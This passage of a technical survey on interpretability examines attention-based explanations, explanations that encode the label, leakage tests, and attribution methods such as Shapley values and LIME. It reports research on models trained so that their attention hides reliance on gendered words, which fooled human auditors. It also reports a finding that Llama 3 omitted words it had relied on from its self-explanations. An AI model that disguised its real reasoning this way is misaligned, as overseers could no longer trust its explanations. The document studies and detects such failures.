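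A third test trains an adversary, a single model that must match the original's predictions on all texts while attending differently. Training produced such models for all four remaining tasks, with F1 scores about equal to the originals', but their attention usually couldn't differ as much from the originals' as Jain and Wallace's search had suggested. The last test uses attention weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word separately. The table gives its F1 scores.

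| Source of the word weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights did better than equal weights on every task, and much better than the adversary's on every task except anaemia. This is good evidence that learned attention picks out informative words, but weaker evidence about how the original model reached its predictions, because a model can barely use a word that is informative in the data.

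*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) later objected that requiring an adversary to repeat the original model's mistakes pushes it towards similar attention, which would make alternative attention patterns look rarer than they are. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), however, reported failed attempts to train such adversaries for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The problem may therefore be worst in classification, which is what an Advocacy Net does.

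The equal-weights test would be easy to run on an Advocacy Net by setting every argument map to 1 and retraining the judge. Fox and Wiens compare only networks with learned maps. But in Hsing and Tu's experiments, the ordinary single-layer network was slightly more accurate on Fashion-MNIST than the Advocacy Net, so the maps probably aren't necessary for that task.

### Attention trained to mislead

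Pruthi and colleagues produced models whose own attention was misleading, which answers the complaint that nobody would ever see the alternative weights. They marked certain words as impermissible and added a penalty to the training objective:

R = −λ · log(1 − total attention on impermissible words)

The penalty is zero when those words receive no attention and grows without limit as their share of attention approaches 100%. The constant λ sets its strength. In one task, models had to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data that the researchers had skewed so that gender helped. Without the penalty, a BiLSTM put 50.3% of its attention on gendered words. With it, that share fell to 0.08%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A model trained without the gendered words reached only 93.3%, so the penalised model was almost certainly still using them.

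Three graduate students, who didn't know about the manipulation, saw 50 biographies with the original attention highlighted and judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. When they saw the manipulated attention, they judged that gender had influenced none. Their trust in the highlighting dropped only from 3.00 to 2.67 on a four-point scale. Three people are a small sample, though they agreed with one another almost perfectly. On a film-review task, the manipulation lowered the BiLSTM's accuracy from 76.9% to 60.6%, although a larger transformer stayed above 90%.

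Models that couldn't mix words before the attention layer avoided the penalty another way, by enlarging the representations of the impermissible words so that even tiny weights on them had an effect. Something similar could happen unintentionally in an Advocacy Net. Its sparsity penalty rewards low weights, and if its judge learns to amplify faint pixels, some of the pixels that matter most will look dark in the maps.

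### What the weights leave out

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out the relation between attention and two other kinds of explanation mathematically, for a transformer with a single layer. With one attention head, meaning one set of attention weights, the model's score is

f = Σ_t α_t · s_t

Here α_t is the attention on word t, and s_t is the score the model would give if that word had all the attention. Suppose "popular" has attention 0.5 and s = 0.1, while "questionable" has attention 0.2 and s = −3. Attention ranks "popular" first, even though it adds only 0.05 to the score and "questionable" subtracts 0.6. Something similar happened in Lopardo and colleagues' example, where attention ranked "popular" highest and none of the other methods did.

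Their main result gives the gradient of the score with respect to e_t, the numbers that represent word t before the attention layer. For one head it is

∂f/∂e_t = α_t · W_vᵀWᵀ + (α_t/√d) · (s_t − f) · W_kᵀq

The matrices W_v and W turn e_t into s_t. W_k and the vector q, which has length d, determine how much attention the word gets. The first term is the effect of changing what the word contributes at its present level of attention. The second is the effect of changing how much attention it gets, and more attention raises the score only if s_t is above the current average, f. Both terms contain α_t, which helps to explain why attention and gradients agree fairly well in simple models. A picture of the attention weights leaves out everything else in the formula, including whether a word counts for or against the class.

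They found a similar result for LIME, which deletes words at random and fits a simple model to the changes in output. LIME's score for a word is approximately 1.5 times α_t · s_t, minus the corresponding amount for the blank that replaces the word. The derivation covers one layer without further nonlinear steps. The LIME result also assumes long texts whose words are all different, but it matched experiments on ordinary reviews fairly closely.

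Attention doesn't explain this model's output even though nothing mixes the words before the attention layer, so keeping inputs separate isn't enough to make attention an explanation. An argument map gives the equivalent of α_t for each pixel, but the judge determines how that weight affects the output. In a deep judge, that effect isn't a fixed number for each pixel.

### Where the dispute stands

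Few researchers now defend raw attention weights as a complete explanation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews cases where removing the heads with the highest weights had little effect, and argues that weights cannot establish causes without interventions on the model. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) adds that attention becomes more diffuse in deeper layers, which makes it hard to trace a prediction to particular inputs.

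According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), two replacements have become standard. Attention rollout averages each layer's matrix of attention weights with an identity matrix, which represents the information a token keeps about itself, and multiplies the results across all layers. This accounts for mixing across layers, but because it uses only attention weights, it can't show whether a token counted for or against a class. Relevance propagation starts from one class's score and distributes it backwards through the whole network, including the parts that attention weights don't cover.

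Recent papers still use attention in explanations. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) uses it as one component of established explanation methods. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents the most attended sentences of a legal case as an explanation and checks whether deleting them changes the predictions. This check follows from the dispute, since the highlighted sentences alone show only what the model weighted heavily.

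The term "attention map" has become ambiguous. *Explaining Explanations* (Escouflaire, Bogaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses "attention maps" for 1,000 French news and opinion articles, but computes them by relevance propagation. A reader needs to find out how an "attention map" was computed before interpreting it.

### One map per class in vision transformers

An ordinary vision transformer produces one attention map per picture, regardless of which class is being considered. The map usually shows how strongly the classification token attends to each patch in the last layer. Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, trained such a network to separate benign from malignant nodules in lung scans. Its attention almost always fell on the nodule, whatever the diagnosis, so the map showed where the nodule was but not why the network classified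 it as benign or malignant.

Their alternative, CDAM, scores each patch for a chosen class c:

S_{i,c} = Σ_j T_ij · ∂f_c/∂T_ij

T_i is the list of numbers representing patch i as it enters the last attention layer, and f_c is the classifier's score for class c. The method multiplies each number in T_i by the rate at which f_c changes with it, then adds the products. The total is the patch's exact contribution to the score if f_c depends linearly on these numbers, and an approximation otherwise.

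Unlike an attention weight or an argument map's weight, a CDAM score can be negative. In a picture with both a burger and a hot dog, choosing one class gives positive scores to that food and mostly zero or negative scores to the other. The maps also show some odd associations. Green parts of other vegetables count towards courgette, and the wrinkles on an elephant's trunk count towards a concept that Brocki and colleagues built from 30 pictures of zebras.

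CDAM doesn't treat information as support for the class just because the network passed it on, but it doesn't undo the mixing, since the patches it scores have already exchanged information in every earlier layer. Brocki and colleagues say it explains only the last block and the classifier. They scale each published heat map separately, so equal brightness in two maps doesn't mean equal scores.

INTR is closer in design to an Advocacy Net. In *A Simple Interpretable Transformer for Fine-Grained Image Classification and Analysis*, Paul, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) give each class its own learned query, a list of numbers that the network compares with the image patches to decide how much attention each patch gets. They write that each class has "to search for itself in an image". For the painted bunting, a bird, they show eight maps per photograph, one for each attention head. Different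 heads can pick out different attributes of a class, so the maps can show the reader more than a single outline of the bird. INTR needs a query for every class, whereas *ComFe* (2024), a related design, uses five queries however many classes there are and explains its predictions by comparing parts of the image with learned examples of each class.

*Prompt-CAM* learns a prompt for each class in a pretrained vision transformer. Each prompt is an extra token that the network processes along with the image patches, and the method classifies the image from the outputs at these tokens. It aims to find the traits that distinguish similar species or breeds, whereas older heat maps tend to blur across the whole animal.

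In both designs, as with argument maps, the maps are part of the computation that produces the prediction, whereas CDAM is calculated afterwards. Each map is also tied more closely to its class than in an Advocacy Net, where the judge can use the trouser evidence as a reason for shirt. But the patches have mixed before the queries or prompts reach them, so the content of a dark patch may still have been used. Standard attention weights must also sum to one, even when the query is for a painted bunting and the photograph shows a car. An INTR map is therefore never blank, whereas an advocate's map can be near zero everywhere, so a reader should check the score for a class before interpreting its INTR map.

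## Checking whether a map gives away the answer by its shape

An advocate's map depends on the whole picture, so the advocate can classify the picture itself and convey the class through its choice of pixels, whatever those pixels contain. Researchers call this encoding. A removed pixel can therefore still influence the verdict by affecting which pixels stay.

The choice of pixels can carry more than enough information to identify the digit. Picking one of 784 pixels can carry log₂ 784, or about 9.6 bits, while naming one of ten digits takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Two pixels give 306,936 possible pairs, or about 18.2 bits, which is enough to name the digit and indicate how certain the selector is.

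If an Advocacy Net stores black as zero, an advocate can signal to the judge only through lit pixels. This hardly limits the signal, since even 100 lit pixels leave room for 6.6 bits. An advocate can send much less than that, because each class has its own slot and the advocate only has to convey yes or no. For example, it could leave its evidence bright or turn it almost black. The judge could then find the class by picking the brightest slot, without responding to any shirt-like feature.

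### High accuracy from a single pixel

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied methods that train two networks together. A selector picks some features of each input, and a predictor classifies the input from those features alone. In L2X, the user fixes the number of selected features, while INVASE adds a penalty for each one. Both methods present the selected features as an explanation.

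The paper proves that such training can make the explanation worthless. Suppose the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty rises with each selected feature. Then the best possible solution selects at most one feature per input. With D features, there are D + 1 ways to select at most one, including selecting none, so each of K ≤ D classes can have its own selection pattern. The predictor only has to learn which pattern goes with which class. Its predictions are then perfect, so selecting more features would only add to the penalty. If the input leaves some doubt about the class, different patterns can stand for different probabilities.

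The lemma doesn't show that training will find this solution, but L2X came close on MNIST, classifying 96.0% of the digits correctly from one pixel each. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, where a method called VIBI reached 72% accuracy from a single pixel in an irrelevant part of the picture.

To measure how much the selected pixel values really reveal, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate network, EVAL-X, on random selections. For each training picture x, a coin toss r_j decides whether pixel j stays. Training maximises the average of

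log q(y | m(x, r))

Here m(x, r) is the picture with a marker in place of each removed pixel, and q is the probability EVAL-X assigns to the true class y. The coin tosses are independent of the picture, so EVAL-X can't learn to predict the class from the pattern of removed pixels. Ideally, it learns the true probability of each class given the visible pixel values.

REAL-X, the paper's own explanation method, trains its predictor in the same way. It then trains a selector to find a small set of pixels from which that predictor can predict accurately. The predictor never adapts to the selector, which is meant to keep the choice of pixels from becoming a code for the answer.

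| Method on MNIST | Accuracy with its own predictor (%) | Accuracy under EVAL-X (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels | 97.8 | not applicable |
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

BASE-X is a control that uses REAL-X's optimisation procedure but trains both networks together, so joint training probably explains most of the difference between the last two rows. BASE-X marked some 1s and 7s by selecting only a few pixels, or none. L2X's 11.4% is about what a network would score by always answering "1", since 1,135 of the 10,000 test digits are 1s.

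Qin and colleagues doubt that EVAL-X can get close to the ideal when there are many features. A coin toss decides whether to keep each of the 784 pixels, so nearly every training picture keeps between 350 and 434 of them. EVAL-X is effectively never trained on single pixels, and 11.4% may therefore understate what one pixel's value reveals. L2X was certainly encoding, because the brightness of one pixel can't identify ten digits 96% of the time. The middle rows are less certain. The paper checked EVAL-X against 2,048 networks, one for every subset of 11 features, and its AUROC was at most 0.027 lower than theirs, but 11 features are a much easier case than 784.

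Retraining a classifier on the masked pictures, as the ROAR benchmark does, would not detect the problem. If L2X marks every 3 with the same pixel, the new classifier will learn that this pixel means 3, just as the original predictor did. Its high accuracy would then seem to show that the pixel mattered. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that tests that delete pixels without retraining can also leak information through the shape of the deleted area.

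The 2021 paper also tested the four methods on 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. A network given the whole X-ray was right 78.0% of the time. L2X scored 75.0% with its own predictor and 54.0% under EVAL-X, and BASE-X scored 74.3% and 51.7%. REAL-X did better under EVAL-X than the other three. Doctors diagnose the condition partly by comparing the width of the heart with that of the chest, so a useful selection should include the edges of both.

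Two radiologists then ranked the four selections for each of 50 X-rays by whether they contained enough information for the diagnosis. The average ranks (1 is best) were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. REAL-X's lead is too large to dismiss, even with only two raters. But the radiologists judged whether the selections looked sufficient and didn't have to make a diagnosis from them, so the ranking is evidence that REAL-X's selections are plausible, not that they are faithful.

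### Deciding factors that never appear

A selector can also show relevant features while hiding why they are relevant. Suppose troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's death. The selector can use the troponin value to pass on only the more predictive image. The predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives, so it loses no accuracy, but a doctor reading the explanation won't learn that troponin mattered.

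Jethani and colleagues call troponin a control-flow feature in this example, and prove that joint training with a penalty favours leaving such features out. They also compared the methods on three established artificial tasks in which one feature always determined which other features mattered. REAL-X selected that feature for every example, while the three jointly trained methods selected it for 24% to 62% of examples, depending on the task.

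*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) found that REAL-X can also give away information through its choice of what to show. The test pictures had four patches, and the colour of one patch determined which of two animal photographs set the label. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it always selected the photograph that set the label, so its choice revealed the colour without showing it. The limit partly forces this result, since one patch can't show both the colour and the animal. But explanations often have strict limits like this, because short ones are easier to read.

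### When the selector already has the answer

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) had described the same failure in text classifiers, calling it degeneration. In its simplest example, the selector picks the first word of a text for one class and the last word for the other. On beer reviews, an existing method tended to select colour words, apparently some colours for good reviews and others for bad ones. It was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a network given the full text, so a code like this can also generalise badly to new data.

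They then gave the selector the class that another network had predicted from the full text. On a balanced set of beer reviews, accuracy from the selected words rose from 81.4% to 87.0%, almost matching the 87.1% from full texts. But a separate network trained on the discarded words also improved, from 74.6% to 85.8%. When words were selected at random, the discarded words gave only 83.1%, so the selector had evidently left out many of the words that mattered. Advocates are in a similar position if their shared encoder computes the class. The paper remedies this by adding an opponent that tries to classify from the words the selector discards.

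### Defining a leak

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give exact definitions. A selector has label leakage if, for some selection,

p(y | visible values) ≠ p(y | visible values, the selector chose them)

The definition of feature leakage uses the same inequality, with the hidden values in place of the class y. Their example has two features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the class is their sum. The selector shows only the first feature if both are 1, only the second if exactly one is 1, and neither if both are 0. The predictor can therefore always tell the sum from which feature, if any, is visible.

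Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector is free of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values it shows. A map that traces the outline of a shirt fails this condition because it leaves out the surrounding pixels for being dark. The condition is so strict that an advocate that sees the whole picture will almost always fail it too. The method they propose, SUWR, meets it by revealing the picture in steps and choosing each new patch using only those already visible, so it makes its first choice without seeing any of the picture. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a fourth method, TabNet, all exceeded the best performance possible without leakage on an artificial task where that limit could be calculated.

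It is therefore useful to ask how much an Advocacy Net's judge relies on the leak. A high EVAL-X score isn't enough to tell. Puli and colleagues define encoding much as Oosterhuis and colleagues define label leakage. They prove that a selection with the highest possible EVAL-X score can't be encoding, but one with a merely good score can be. In their four-patch task, where higher scores are better, showing both the colour and the relevant animal scored −0.34. Showing the relevant animal without the colour, which is encoding, scored −0.41, still better than the −0.61 for always showing the same animal patch, which can't encode anything.

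Their alternative, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for any information about the class that the choice of patches reveals beyond the visible values. With this penalty, the encoding selection drops to −0.87 and the fixed one stays at −0.61. Another network has to estimate the penalty, and errors in that estimate can matter a lot because the paper multiplies it by 20. STRIPE-X also detected encoding in explanations written by the language model Llama 3, even though the prompt told the model to include every word it had relied on.

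Each argument map is made for one class, which creates a further problem. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that an explanation made for a chosen class can make that class look more likely than it is by leaving out evidence against it. In one example, a patient's chance of readmission is 55% given the full hospital note, but appears to be 80% when the word "denies" is left out of "denies chest pain". If the true label determines which class the explanation is for, the selected features can predict the label better than the full input does. Anyone who evaluates the trouser map only on pictures of trousers will therefore overrate it.

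### Four tests for an Advocacy Net

Fox and Wiens didn't check for encoding, but anyone with a trained network and some unused test pictures can. The tests below keep the advocates and the judge frozen.

The first check is to train a new classifier to predict the label from the ten maps without the picture, and a simpler one to predict it from only the total weight of each map. If neither beats guessing on new pictures, the maps probably contain no usable signal. If the totals are enough, the judge may be picking the map with the largest total. High accuracy from the full maps is harder to interpret, because a map that traces a shirt shows the shirt's outline. If the classifier can name the garment from the maps but people can't, recognisable outlines don't explain its accuracy. Even then, the test shows only that a signal exists, since the judge isn't involved and never receives the weights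 over black pixels.

To check whether the judge responds to such a signal, the next test replaces the picture with a uniform grey one, so that the evidence for class i is a_i times a constant. Any accuracy above guessing must then come from the maps, although it could come from recognisable outlines in them. Accuracy near 10% doesn't rule out such a signal, because the judge has never trained on flat grey pictures and may fail for that reason alone. It's worth trying several shades of grey.

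Swapping maps between real pictures avoids the artificial picture. For example, we can multiply a shirt's pixels by all ten maps from a picture of trousers. If the judge answers "shirt", it followed the pixels, and if it answers "trousers", it followed the maps. Any other answer probably means that the combination was too unfamiliar. The test should cover many pairs, including pairs from the same class, because if one shirt's maps already ruin the classification of another shirt, failures between classes mean little. Frequent "trousers" answers are strong evidence of a signal in the maps, unless the maps cut a trouser shape out of the shirt that people can also see.

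The last test scores the maps with an independent evaluator like EVAL-X. The evaluator is best trained on maps from other, randomly chosen pictures, which have realistic shapes but are unrelated to the picture they now cover. Masks made by coin tosses would be a poor choice, because argument maps have graded weights and may keep far more or far less than half the picture. The test gives the evaluator all ten pieces of evidence and compares its accuracy with the judge's. If the judge does much better, and the evaluator does well on the kind of masks it trained on, the judge is probably using something other than the pixel values.

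The next step is to train a version of the evaluator that receives one piece of evidence at a time, and score each map on pictures of every class. If the trouser evidence greatly raises the judge's probability of trousers but barely affects the evaluator's, the signal is probably in the trouser slot. A small difference between the two effects is reassuring but doesn't rule out encoding, since a map that hides a deciding factor can still score well.

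All four tests rely on the maps multiplying raw pixels. If a map multiplies features inside a network instead, information can leak through those features whatever the map's shape. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) tested several image classifiers that explain their decisions by pointing to parts of a picture. When the networks had to process each part in isolation, ProtoPNet and ProtoPFormer lost between 14 and 67 points of accuracy, depending on the dataset. The accuracy of SOP, which processes its groups of features separately by design, changed by at most five points.

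If the tests find a signal, one remedy is to change what fills the gaps. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, say that L2X, INVASE and REAL-X share a weakness, which is that they fill gaps with a constant. They use several random samples instead. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, use graded masks very like argument maps. They replace a pixel x with m·x + (1 − m)·x̂, where m is its weight and x̂ is drawn at random from that pixel's values across the data. They found no leakage in their experiments, though they accept that a predictor could in principle learn to recognise the replacements. This seems a greater risk with photographs, where independently drawn pixels look like static.

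### Which training rewards a signal

The three training schemes probably differ in how strongly they reward encoding. This is an inference from their objectives, not an experimental finding.

End-to-end training, as in the Multi-Attention Net, should give maps the most incentive to encode the answer in their shape. The maps and the judge share one loss, the same arrangement that produced L2X's single pixel. Any code that helps the judge lowers that loss, and the sparsity penalty favours a code of a few bright pixels over a full picture. The incentive is smaller if the penalty is weak, because the maps can then pass on nearly everything and the judge can classify the picture without help from a code.

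An honest advocate shares the judge's objective on pictures of its own class, so it gains from any pattern the judge associates with that class. But the pattern is informative only if it is missing from other pictures, and nothing trains the advocate to leave it out of those, because the honest loss on them is zero. The pattern may therefore spread to every picture, in which case the judge would learn to ignore it. But the judge can use the pattern if it stays mostly within the class, which may happen because the encoder represents other classes differently. Honest training therefore rewards encoding, but less reliably.

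A competing advocate gains by sending its signal on every picture. A signal that is always present carries no information, so the judge should learn to discount it. Competition should therefore eliminate any code an advocate can produce regardless of the picture, and leave only signals that depend on the pixels. The competing network collapses once its judge stops learning, which fits this account because the advocates can then exploit whatever signals the judge last relied on.

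The sparsity penalty may still let the maps reveal some information about the answer. If dimming parts of a shirt picture can't make it look like trousers, the trouser advocate can lower its loss only by darkening its map, and a dark slot then indicates that the picture doesn't show trousers. But if the judge came to rely on this, the advocate could lower its loss by brightening the map again, so the signal might not last. The swapping test could check the whole argument. If the argument is right, the Multi-Attention Net will follow swapped maps most often and the competing network least often.

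## Attributing the verdict to advocates and image regions

Tests for encoding measure how a judge behaves across many pictures. To defend or dispute a single verdict, a person needs an attribution, a score for how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Most attribution methods are post-hoc, meaning they explain a network after training and treat it as a function that turns an input into a number. An Advocacy Net contains several such functions, and they can give different results for the same picture.

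The whole system is a function of the picture, F_c(x), where c is the class whose probability we want to explain. The judge alone is a function of the evidence, J_c(E). Each advocate is also a function of the picture, but its output is a grid, so we have to reduce it to one number before most methods can explain it. For example, we could use the total weight that the trouser map gives to the left side of a shirt.

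Suppose all ten maps erase a shirt's collar, but the advocates highlight the sleeves only when the picture has a collar. An attribution for the whole system will give the collar a high score. An attribution for the judge can't, because the judge never received the collar, so it gives the high score to the sleeves. Both attributions are correct. We need the one for the whole system to find out which change to the photograph would change the verdict. The one for the judge helps a person read the ten pieces of evidence, since only it can show whether the trouser evidence counted for or against trousers. Explaining an advocate is useful when its map looks odd and we want to know what in the picture caused that.

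### Content and maps in the gradient

The gradient with respect to each pixel is the simplest attribution. In an Advocacy Net it has two parts, because the map in the product e_{i,p} = a_{i,p}(x) · x_p itself depends on the whole picture. Brightening pixel q changes the evidence at q directly, and it may also change the weights of any map at any pixel p. Write g_{i,p} = ∂J_c/∂e_{i,p} for the judge's sensitivity to pixel p in slot i. The product rule then gives

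∂F_c/∂x_q = Σ_i g_{i,q} · a_{i,q} + Σ_i Σ_p g_{i,p} · x_p · ∂a_{i,p}/∂x_q

The single sum is the content term, which measures the effect of pixel q's brightness with the maps held fixed. The double sum is the map term, which measures the effect of pixel q on what the advocates pass on.

In an example with one advocate and two pixels, the judge outputs the evidence at pixel 1. The map erases pixel 2 and gives pixel 1 a weight of 1 − x_2. If x_1 = 0.8 and x_2 = 0.5, the output is 0.4. Pixel 1 has a gradient of 0.5, all of it from the content term. Pixel 2 has a content term of zero, because the judge never receives it, but its map term is −0.8, so the erased pixel has the larger effect on the output.

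Standard software can separate the terms with two backward passes through the network, one normal and one that treats the maps as constants. The normal pass gives the full gradient, the constant-map pass gives the content term, and the difference between them is the map term. The content term is a sum over ten advocates, so we can display it as ten pictures, one for each. A large map term doesn't prove encoding, because a map that traces a shirt's outline also moves when the outline does. But an explanation that shows only the content term omits the map term's part of the verdict.

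Gradients describe the effects of tiny changes. To test a bigger change, such as blanking out the collar, we can compare the result using the original maps with the result when the advocates compute new ones. If the probability of shirt stays at 0.90 with the old maps and falls to 0.55 with the new ones, blanking the collar affects the probability only by changing the maps.

### Removing pieces of evidence

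Occlusion scores a region R by the drop in output when it disappears:

score(R) = f(x) − f(x without R)

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) describes the usual version of occlusion, which slides a square patch over the picture and covers one position at a time. Covering k regions this way takes k + 1 evaluations of the judge. A four-by-four patch has 625 positions on a 28 by 28 picture, so it takes 626 evaluations. Scoring the ten advocates takes only 11, because we can blank one slot at a time.

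An invented example shows what occlusion can miss. A judge like the one in the two-class network that Fox and Wiens trained on 4s and 9s is given a handwritten 9, divided into a top stroke (which closes the loop), a left stroke and a stem. With no regions visible, the judge gives "9" a probability of 0.50. The left stroke alone leaves the probability at 0.50, the top stroke alone raises it to 0.60, and the two together raise it to 0.90. The stem never changes the probability.

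Leaving one region out of the full picture gives the top stroke a score of 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 and the left stroke 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. These scores add up to 0.70, but the two strokes together raise the probability by only 0.40. Adding one region at a time to an empty picture gives the top stroke 0.10 and the left stroke 0, which add up to only a quarter of the rise. The two methods disagree because each stroke raises the probability more when the other is present.

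The opposite problem is probably more common with advocates, because a stroke missing from one slot may still appear in another. If two slots contain the stroke and the judge needs it in only one of them, blanking just one changes nothing, so occlusion gives both advocates a score of zero.

Shapley values avoid both problems by considering every combination. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Let v(S) be the judge's output when it receives only the pieces in the set S. With k pieces in total, the Shapley value of piece i is

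φ_i = Σ_S [v(S with i) − v(S)] / (k · C(k − 1, |S|))

The sum runs over every set S of the other pieces, and C(k − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The formula averages the gain from adding piece i over all sets of each size, then averages over the sizes. This equals the average gain from piece i when the pieces are added in random order. The top stroke adds 0.10 in the half of the orders where it comes before the left stroke and 0.40 in the other half, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The left stroke adds either 0 or 0.30, so its value is 0.15. The scores always add up to the difference between the full and the empty input, here 0.40.

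Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several attribution methods into one framework, called SHAP. They proved that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only one satisfies a set of desirable properties. Calculating it exactly requires the model's output for all 2^k subsets of k features. Fifty image regions have about 10^15 subsets, so practical versions rely on sampling.

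For the ten advocates, though, there are only 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of filled and blank slots. The advocates run once, and the judge then runs on every combination. Each run returns the probabilities of all ten classes, so the same 1,024 runs give ten exact scores for each class, a hundred in all. A negative score for the trouser advocate on the trouser class would mean that its evidence, on average, lowered the probability of trousers. Fox and Wiens didn't report anything like this, but it would be easy to add to their experiments. The number of judge runs doubles with each extra class, but they already consider their architecture infeasible for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

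### LIME

Fox and Wiens suggest interpreting the trained network and cite LIME as the method. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain any classifier. It is model-agnostic, meaning that it needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs.

1. Divide the picture into regions. By default these are superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.
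2. Make many copies of the picture, each with a random selection of regions hidden.
3. Run the classifier on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which regions are visible, and use its coefficients as the scores.

If z_{n,j} is 1 when region j is visible in copy n and 0 otherwise, the fit chooses the coefficients w to minimise

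Σ_n π_n · (f_n − w_0 − Σ_j w_j · z_{n,j})² + penalty(w)

Here f_n is the classifier's output for copy n, and π_n is the copy's weight. The original version keeps the explanation short by allowing only a fixed number of nonzero coefficients. The standard image software, as described in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), makes 1,000 copies, hides each region with probability one half, and applies a mild penalty to large coefficients instead of limiting their number. It usually displays the five regions with the highest scores. The weight of a copy is exp(−d²/(2 · 0.25²)), where d is 1 minus the square root of the share of regions still visible. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network in 2016, but 1,000 evaluations take little time for a judge as small as those in an Advocacy Net.

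If every combination of the three regions counts equally, the best linear fit in the example is

0.425 + 0.25 · top + 0.15 · left

It predicts 0.825 for the full 9, where the judge gives 0.90, and is off by the same 0.075 on every other combination. Its R², the share of the variation in the judge's output that it explains, is about 0.79. The coefficients equal the Shapley values only because no more than two regions matter. Garreau and Mardaoui calculated that when a detector responds only if a whole shape is lit, and the shape spans p regions, LIME with broad weights gives each region a score of about 1/2^(p−1). Runs on MNIST digits matched this closely. With four regions, each gets 0.125, whereas the Shapley values would be 0.25. Cutting a shape into more regions therefore makes it fade from a LIME explanation, even though the detector hasn't changed.

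The weights also affect the scores. With the software's default weights and no penalty, the coefficients for the two strokes become about 0.33 and 0.23. If the weights fell off much faster, only the original and the copies missing a single region would count, and the scores would approach the leave-one-out values of 0.40 and 0.30. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) note in *GLIME* that a different choice of weights, with no penalty, turns the same regression into KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. These methods disagree largely because they weight partial pictures differently.

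| Method | Top stroke | Left stroke | What the score tells the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region at a time | 0.10 | 0 | How much the region does on its own |
| Leave one out | 0.40 | 0.30 | How much the verdict would lose without it |
| Shapley values | 0.25 | 0.15 | Its share of the total rise from 0.50 to 0.90 |
| Unweighted linear fit | 0.25 | 0.15 | Its average effect over all partial pictures |
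| Linear fit, LIME's default weights | 0.33 | 0.23 | Its average effect, mostly in fuller pictures |

The left stroke is useless without the top one, but no row shows this. Showing it requires another number, the interaction, which is 0.90 − 0.60 − 0.50 + 0.50 = 0.30. Adding this term to the linear fit makes the fit exact. Ten advocates form 45 pairs, and the 1,024 outputs are already enough to calculate the interaction for each pair.

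Interactions can make the scores useless. For the judge that accepts a class only if exactly one of two cells is lit, both cells have Shapley values of zero in a picture where both are lit, as if neither mattered. The unweighted linear fit also gives zeros, but its R² is zero too, so the reader can at least see that the fit is poor. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend showing a measure of fit like this with every explanation, because a linear model can't describe a classifier that is strongly nonlinear even near the picture being explained.

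### LIME's record on images

LIME's original experiments were mostly about text. To test whether it finds the features a classifier uses, Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers that relied on at most ten words in any product review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average, using 15,000 samples per explanation. In another experiment, people compared explanations from two classifiers that distinguished religious from atheist writing. The first scored 94.0% on the usual test set and 57.3% on new websites, while the second scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Most people picked the second, which they would have rejected based on the usual test scores.

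In the best-known experiment, researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The change is large, but every student saw the same pictures twice and there was no comparison group. Snow is also an easy case for superpixels, because it fills large patches of similar colour.

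*SAM* (2020) found that LIME's image maps often changed with the random seed and the number of samples, which contradicts Ribeiro and colleagues' earlier description of the method as "fairly robust to sampling noise". Tan and colleagues explained 100 ImageNet photographs with ten different seeds each. At the default kernel width, the 20 highest-scoring regions from two runs had an overlap of about 0.4 (shared regions divided by all regions in either list), even with more than 2,000 samples. This means the two runs agreed on about 11 regions out of 20. R² was close to zero, so the linear model predicted almost nothing.

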